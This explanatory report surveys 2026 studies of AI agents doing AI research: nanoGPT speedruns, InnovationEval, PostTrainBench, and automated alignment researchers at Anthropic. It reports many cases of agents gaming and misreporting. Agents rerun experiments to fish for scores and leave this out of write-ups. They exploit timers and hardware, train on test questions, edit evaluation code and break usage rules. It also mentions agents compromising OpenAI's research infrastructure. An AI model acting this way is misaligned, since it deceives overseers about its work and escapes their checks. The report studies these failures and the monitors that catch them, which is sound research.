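Weaker models often gave up on a family of methods after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful form of normalisation because of scaling bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and saved the eight-run test for recipes that were likely to pass.

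The agents also revisited earlier decisions. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new normalisation step had made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

In 42 of about 100 runs, the agents discovered for themselves that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss only slightly, much less than changing the seed does. This allows a more precise comparison. If two recipes' results on a shared seed have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

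σ·√(2(1 − ρ)).

With different seeds, ρ is zero and the result is 1.41σ. If sharing a seed raised ρ to 0.9, the result would be 0.45σ. Matching that precision with different seeds would take ten times as many runs.

Some agents built small simulations before training models. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients for Newton–Schulz, the formula that Muon uses to even out the strong and weak directions in an update. The usual coefficients left the strengths spread between 0.68 and 1.13, while the new ones brought them all within 0.1% of 1. But the model trained with the new coefficients had a slightly higher loss, 3.28895 compared with 3.28684 for the usual ones. The difference may be partly chance, but there was no reason in this result to prefer the more exact calculation.

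Prime Intellect concluded that no run had produced a fundamentally new method, since all the winning ingredients resembled published ones. It could not tell whether this was due to the models' limits or the contest's design. It was also not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest would help train larger models.

### Borrowed ideas in the May runs

Agents had more help in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), which describes two weeks of work in the spring by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, covering about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached 2,930 steps, below the human record of 2,990 at the time, but both agents could read the contest's public entries and relied heavily on them. In one session, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

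People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Opus repeatedly stopped to ask what to do next, despite instructions to continue, and was idle for about 22 hours in the first session. After one restart, Opus looked at the public entries again and found Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that became part of its record.

GPT-5.5's result was worse in August (3,234 steps) than in May (2,950 steps). In May it could use other people's entries and some of Opus's earlier work, which probably explains much of the difference, though its August run also lasted only 1.1 days. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all beat the May human record in August without internet access. They may have learned some of the relevant methods in training, since the models have different knowledge cutoffs.

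### Trying to match a new method

Any improvement counts in the speedrun, including one from a textbook. InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI, instead requires agents to come up with a new training technique. The test compares their result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-invented technique from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

When language models learn to write code by reinforcement learning, they usually receive a single reward for each attempt. If a long program fails, this reward does not show which part was wrong. SDPO also uses feedback such as an error message, in three steps:

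1. The model attempts the problem and receives feedback.
2. The same model, now with the feedback in its input, recalculates the probability of every token in its attempt.
3. Training moves the model's original predictions, which it made without the feedback, towards the new ones.

If the error message shows that a loop ran one time too many, the token that set the end of the loop should become much less likely, while the probabilities of most other tokens hardly change. The model therefore gets a separate signal for each token without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

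*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on. The agent had to think of a technique, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying methods it already knew, but its technique made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's share was 2%, effectively no improvement, according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

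Both agents had tried to raise their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. This is a form of reward hacking, or raising a score in ways its designers did not intend. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it had recognised that they did not improve the method. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. People had to check the experiments to find out what had worked.

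### When the agent already knows the answer

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) is designed to test how well agents put known ideas into practice, which is a separate skill from inventing them. For each of 19 nanoGPT records, an agent receives the previous record's script and tries to reproduce the improvement, with or without hints.

InnovationEval became a similar test for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, but never mentioned the method in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave the paper to the original Fable 5. None of these attempts matched the published result, so getting the method to work was an obstacle as well as coming up with the idea.

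### A faster image classifier, after regrading

A smaller test in July 2026 produced a real improvement but also a lot of reward hacking. Agents had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, as quickly as possible on one A100 processor. They started from a record of 1.98 seconds, set by the company Hiverge. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat it.

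Fable 5 sped up training by shrinking the images from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24 for the first few passes through the data, then to 28 by 28, before using the full size. The early steps then take much less computation, which more than offsets the slightly longer schedule. This technique was common in contests on larger images but had not appeared in public entries for this one. Opus 4.8 had also listed it, then dropped it on the mistaken grounds that an existing solution already used it.

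The automatic scores showed an improvement of 22.0% for Fable 5, but it had used reward hacking. It had moved part of the work to before the timer started, resubmitted solutions to try to get a faster machine, and left the processor idle for a minute before each timed run to let it cool. After removing the reward hacking and running the best solution 200 times, the researchers found an improvement of 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds.

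Fable 5 often turned to such tricks just after it had reported that its work was complete and received an automatic message to keep improving. In its notes, it used the word "genuine" only for the real speed-ups. Prime Intellect's monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports on the nanoGPT runs, where agents could not alter the seeds or the program that checked their records. This contrast suggests that whether agents cheat depends at least as much on the details of the test as on the choice of model.

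### Why the two main tests give different impressions

Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap in Prime Intellect's study but achieved only 2% of the human improvement in Epoch AI's. A shortage of computing time does not explain the difference. The nanoGPT contest used about 1,670 GPU-hours (8.7 days on eight processors), a little over half of what Fable 5 had for InnovationEval.

The percentages measure different things. The 690-step gap on the nanoGPT track is the sum of many small improvements, so an agent can close much of it by combining and tuning known methods. SDPO is a single idea, and an agent that misses it may gain almost nothing. The nanoGPT agents could also test hundreds of changes against a precise score.

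Even within the nanoGPT speedrun, the result depends on the starting point and the rules. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test from the company Intology in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 processors and no internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

InnovationEval is also a narrow test because it compares the agents with only one human paper. Epoch AI chose a method that had already proved successful, and most new ideas from human researchers would probably not have matched it either. The 2% and 15% results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that agents struggle to invent methods, although the failed novelty session in May also suggests this.

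Results since August have not settled this question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, on coding and optimisation tasks, public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. This is consistent with the agents' success at reducing the number of steps, but it does not test whether they can invent a new method.

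On the original nanoGPT track, the largest recent gain came from one person's idea. In June, an AI research system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page (2026). By late October, the record was 39.9 seconds. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then reduced it to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints retrieved using n-grams (short sequences of tokens). Training became about six times faster, a larger improvement than all the other records since 2025 combined.

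Brunborg's result shows that large improvements were still possible on a problem that people and agents had worked on for more than two years. But an agent on the fewest-steps track could not have used this idea, because the rules there allow changes only to the optimiser and its settings, not to the model. This restriction may partly explain why Prime Intellect saw so little novelty.

The fewest-steps track ignores how long each step takes, so an agent can win with a method that makes training slower overall. Epoch AI took training time into account, which is one reason Sol's share fell from 35% to 15%.

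## Agents that carry out post-training, in a benchmark and inside laboratories

The nanoGPT contests cover only pretraining, where one number, the loss on new text, shows whether a change has helped. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and whoever does this has to decide what makes an assistant good before they can measure whether a change has helped.

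### Two stages with many choices

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on requests paired with good answers, using the same loss as in pretraining but computed only on the answer's tokens. The designer chooses where the examples come from, how many to use and how to divide them among subjects.

Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives an advantage of

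A = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, each has an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The designer therefore also has to find questions of suitable difficulty.

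A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a reward for medical advice or creative writing needs a judge, and someone has to tell the judge what to look for. Training that improves mathematics may also make a model worse at conversation. If one model is better at mathematics and another is better at conversation, someone has to decide how much each ability counts before the two can be ranked.

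### Ten hours and no starter code

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work agents could do alone. They gave each agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 processor, but no starter code, training data or hyperparameters. A full test pairs each of four base models, of up to four billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for a total of 28 jobs. The leading agents did each job three times.

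In one job, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent searched for public coding examples, wrote a filter to remove any that overlapped with the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, the run hit a time limit with training 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and restored a missing file that the model needed to load, and the model then scored 28.7%. A final run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

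The best agent overall, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the official instruction-tuned versions of the same four models averaged 51.1%. The table shows average scores over the four models, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
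| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (medical dialogue) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Each benchmark's weight in the average is proportional to

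1 / (official score − base score),

so benchmarks where official post-training gained little count for more. One point on AIME is worth about three on BFCL.

More than a third of Opus 4.6's gain over the base models came from BFCL, which tests whether a model can write a correct command for another program. Another quarter came from GPQA, where the models it trained scored 25.5%, about the same as the 25% expected from random guessing. Base models score below chance on GPQA because they often fail to answer in the required format, so much of the GPQA gain probably came from learning the format.

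Showing the base models a few solved examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1% without any training. The six benchmarks other than function calling contribute 18.0 points to that average and 17.5 points to Opus 4.6's. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach around 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They think approaching the official models' scores will probably require reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model, or new methods.

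### What the agents chose

The agents could use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on SFT. Only agents using Claude models tried GRPO, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. The agents chose their own experiments, but from a narrow range. They often wrote several versions of a training script, sometimes as many as ten, but mostly changed the data, formatting and hyperparameters.

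Many agents stopped well before the ten hours were up, and Opus 4.5 made little progress after the first five, so lack of time was not the only problem. The software around the language model also mattered. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% with OpenAI's own Codex program and 7.7% with OpenCode, an open-source alternative, although the second figure comes from a single run of each job.

By July 2026, newer models were doing better on a variant called PostTrainBench Lite. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 50.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5.5. Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 51.5%. Because Lite is a different version of the test, these scores do not show that agents had caught up with the official models' 51.1%.

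### A specialist against a general assistant

The agents in *PostTrainBench* beat official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. On the same test, an agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official release, which Hugging Face had post-trained for tool use. On GPQA, an agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 33%, two points above Google's version.

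Google had to train one model to converse, reason, write code, work in many languages and behave safely. The agent only needed a high score on one function-calling test, and a model that had lost every other ability would have scored just as well. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, but much of that goes into abilities the test does not measure. The 89% shows that an agent can train a good specialist in ten hours, but not that it could have made Google's assistant.

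In the overall averages, the difference favours the agents, because an agent could submit a separate specialist model for each of the seven tests, while each official model had to take them all. Even so, the best agent's average was less than half that of the official models.

Agents could also run the evaluation script for their target benchmark while they worked, so they could choose between versions of a model using the same questions that would determine its final score. This risks the overtuning that Schneider and colleagues measured.

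### Broken rules

The function-calling result needs further caution because the public copy of the BFCL data has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained three of the four base models on this section. When a run breaks the rules, they replace its score with the untrained model's, so the run that reached 89% presumably passed their check.

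Other agents copied test questions into their training data, sometimes disguised as new examples, or worked backwards from the marking criteria. One agent submitted someone else's instruction-tuned model after its own training failed. In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent had edited the evaluation code to raise its score.

The organisers responded by adding prohibitions to the instructions and having another language model inspect the code from every run. They also forbade agents to use the supplied OpenAI account for anything except marking answers. One agent acknowledged this rule about two and a half hours into a run, then broke it around seven hours in, when the rule was probably no longer in its context.

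These measures did not stop the cheating. In a later group of agents, the inspecting model flagged 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6 had the best average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were on HumanEval, so penalties probably explain part of its low score there.

The organisers also had to decide what counted as cheating. An agent may look at the test questions but not train on them, and the inspecting model must treat unclear cases as violations. Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions the model it was training got wrong, then generated training examples to fix those errors. Engineers often do this with validation data, but here it counted as contamination because the errors came from the test itself.

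### GPT-5.6 Sol trains GPT-5.6 Luna

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the largest model, Sol, had post-trained the smallest, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher used a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex to instruct Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable processors, start the training script and check that everything was running properly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

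Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol's task was to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job, not to devise a complete training recipe. Liu still called this "a huge deal" and estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

Sol therefore carried out the work and did some of the technical design. Adapting the configuration may have required judgement, since settings that suit a large model can be wrong for a small one. (People usually do the reverse, tuning a small model and carrying its settings over to a large one.) But OpenAI had already settled most of the recipe and decided to make a cheap, fast model.

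The agents in *PostTrainBench* had the opposite problem, because they started with no recipe. InnovationEval is a better test of whether Sol can invent a training method, and there Sol achieved only 15% of the improvement from a human technique. Liu's figure of two weeks measures the labour that Sol saved, but does not show whether Luna turned out better or worse than it would have with people running the job.

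### What OpenAI's agents do all day

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers the whole research organisation. By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

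OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI, which divides research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, all categories had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output.

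This suggests that agents mainly carry out decisions, but it is weak evidence about how many decisions they make, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. An agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence, then need thousands of lines of code to test the alternative.

The record of human interventions is more informative. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. However, a count of interventions does not distinguish correcting a file name from changing the experiment.

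Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents may not be the only cause, since the company's computing capacity had also grown significantly.

According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, whose share of processors fell by 59.2% the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the restriction changed which models researchers worked on much more than how much training they did.

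### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested whether its models could choose the next step in a research project. It gave them records of real research sessions and compared their suggestions with what the researchers had done. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that each record stopped just before the researcher took a wrong turn. It says that Opus 4.5 suggested a better step than the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025, and that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so in 64%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* instead says the percentages measure how often Claude matched the researcher's judgement.

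If BeInCrypto's description is right, the test favours the model because it leaves out the occasions when the researcher chose well. A model could win 64% of the time and still have worse judgement overall. The rise from 51% is better evidence because it compares two models on the same kind of problem.

Choosing a goal is a different skill, and BeInCrypto reports that Anthropic cautioned that Claude has not yet shown the research taste to decide which problems matter most. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic also claims that people make only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions". Both could be true if most of these decisions are small ones within a project that a person chose.

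### What it means to lead 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

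Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it depends on how those models interpret "led". Claude did the work under human supervision, and a model that plans and runs a month of experiments could count as leading the work even if a person chose the question. The sharp rise since February is more convincing than the exact figure, if the rating method stayed the same.

The figure also does not translate directly into faster progress. If the 26% is work that people would otherwise have done, and it now takes none of their time, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast, or 1/(1 − 0.26), assuming nothing else changed. Any larger gain would have to come from the other 74%, where Claude may still save people a lot of time without leading the work.

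Counts of code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

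### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff then worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with a combined effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

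The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks:

speed-up = (index points per year since October 2025) / (index points per year before)

METR's central estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

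Whether progress seems to be accelerating also depends on which models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that progress across Anthropic's public models alone could be a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better versions of itself.) Including models that Anthropic had not released makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

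METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. He also warns that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

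According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life". This fits the Luna case, in which Sol saved experts time on an existing recipe.

Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz infers from this that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

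People at Anthropic also had to decide when AI-driven acceleration called for a response, for which the company's safety policy sets a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

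## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

When Sol trained Luna, it started from a recipe that people had mostly settled. Anthropic gave its agents more freedom on a problem from alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that nine agents had invented training methods that scored far higher than anything two human researchers had achieved.

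### Learning from a weaker teacher

People train today's AI assistants partly by judging their answers. If models become much more capable than people, those judgements will contain more mistakes, and the models may learn those mistakes. Nobody can yet test this on superhuman models, so researchers instead use a small model in place of the human to supervise a larger one. Collin Burns and colleagues set out this weak-to-strong problem in 2023.

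In Anthropic's version, the teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. The teacher labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the student has to learn from them without seeing the correct labels. The researchers also train a copy of the student on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

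PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. If the student instead learns from the teacher and reaches 65%, it has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.25. At 80% its PGR would be 1, and at 55%, worse than its teacher, it would be −0.25. If the gap were only 4 points, a chance difference of one point would change the PGR by 0.25 instead of 0.05, so the score is useful only when the two models are far apart in accuracy.

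### Nine agents and two people

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the labels the teacher was most confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23.

They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, could read the others' findings and code, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had reached a PGR of 0.97. The whole run cost about $18,000.

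The two people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Working eight-hour days for a week, the people put in about 112 hours. *Takes on automating alignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that people could have beaten the agents by running as many experiments. That may be true, but being able to run that many at $22 an hour is a real advantage for the agents.

A more serious problem is that the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test data into validation data. The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and found new ways after the researchers patched the system. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, says the company detected and disqualified these entries.

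### Deciding which labels to trust

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's labels:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, using several prompts and showing the two answers in both orders. This gives a first estimate.
2. Estimate how often the teacher makes mistakes on examples of this kind, based on its confidence, the student's opinion and how consistent that opinion is.
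3. Combine the two estimates into a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
5. Use the trained student's predictions to improve the estimates, and train again.

The second step has no correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's labels most likely, given the student's predictions on the same examples.

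The third step is Bayes' rule. Suppose the student's first estimate gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. On examples of this kind, the teacher chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The probability that A is better is then

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28/0.46 ≈ 0.61,

so the student trains on a label that leans towards A, against its teacher. If the teacher were right 90% of the time on such examples, the result would be 0.21 and the label would still favour B.

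Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, used evolution strategies, as VeLO's outer loop did. It rewarded the student for confident answers that did not depend on the order of the two options. A much simpler method, with a PGR of 0.68, trained first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about and then on all of them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. They found most of the ideas intuitive, and checking them took far less time than thinking of them would have.

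### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers next tried two of the methods on tasks the agents had not used in their search, allowing new hyperparameters but no other changes. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging code, about double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relies heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which are much less accurate for code.

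They also tried the five-step posterior-label method above on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. In the worked example, if the student's first estimate had been 50% instead of 70%, the probability for A would have been 40%, and the label would still have favoured the teacher's answer. The researchers had asked for the model's preferences in only one simple way, and suspect that a better way would have helped.

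Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies the tested method as the one that scored 0.78. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results "vanished in production", which goes too far because neither the announcement nor the technical account reports a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

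### What the agents were given

People chose the problem, the score and the two models, which were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. They also worked hard to make the data difficult to exploit. For the coding task, for example, they included equal numbers of right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess the answer from the difficulty. The agents still found ways to exploit the mathematics and coding data, so the researchers used only the chat data for the main search.

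Each agent also received its own deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools to examine a model's internal workings or changing how much each training example counted. A second team of nine agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and still reached a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. The directions seem to have added roughly another 0.3.

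To measure how varied the agents' ideas were, the researchers had Claude sort them into eleven families and calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on the same family, H is 0, and if they work on nine different ones, it is about 3.17. Entropy stayed higher in the team with directions and fell quickly in the other.

More detailed guidance made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a workflow of proposing an idea, planning, coding and running the full experiment, agents started long training runs before checking whether an idea's basic assumption held. Without the workflow, they first tested the assumption with a small experiment. Giving agents a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked badly, because many sounded good but failed. These lessons come from development runs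 that the researchers did not repeat at full scale, and the comparison of starting directions used only one team of each kind.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role people played in this research. But people also provided the problem, the score and the data. The next study suggests that the directions were the easiest of these contributions to do without.

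### Ten kinds of bad behaviour

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a problem closer to ordinary post-training. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training, and the agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

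Each method was again scored by the share of a gap it closed, this time the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring a benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

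For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the result depended on people assembling several different tests of each behaviour. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and none of the attempts that involved cheating became a reported method.

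Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison.

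They ran a fairer test of human directions, starting 30 new runs from the human ideas and letting the agents in another 30 choose their own. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. In these experiments, scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

This does not necessarily contradict the April result, since the April directions were vague hints and these were specific proposals. The August agents also began with a survey of published research, which was another source of human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. In a test with one run per condition, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

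The August study also had more success with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on Petri, a tool in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. The released model scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising this same score, which covers only the ten behaviours, and the researchers caution that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

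### The argument over research taste

Researchers call the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions "taste". *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, for choosing a problem, and tactical taste, for choosing how to tackle it.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents may not need taste if they try enough different things. They point out that the posterior-label idea, though it sounds elegant, may do worse in practice than simply training a model on its own outputs. Anthropic thinks that running many experiments might make up for poor judgement about which to run. Both arguments are about tactical taste, on a problem where people had already made the strategic choice and an agent can test an idea and get a numerical result in a couple of hours.

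Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April study, had argued in January in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their alignment research time on decisions based on taste. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter, and he doubts that AI will take this over within 18 months. Africa could still be right even if these decisions take little time, because a decision made in an afternoon can determine what a team does for months.

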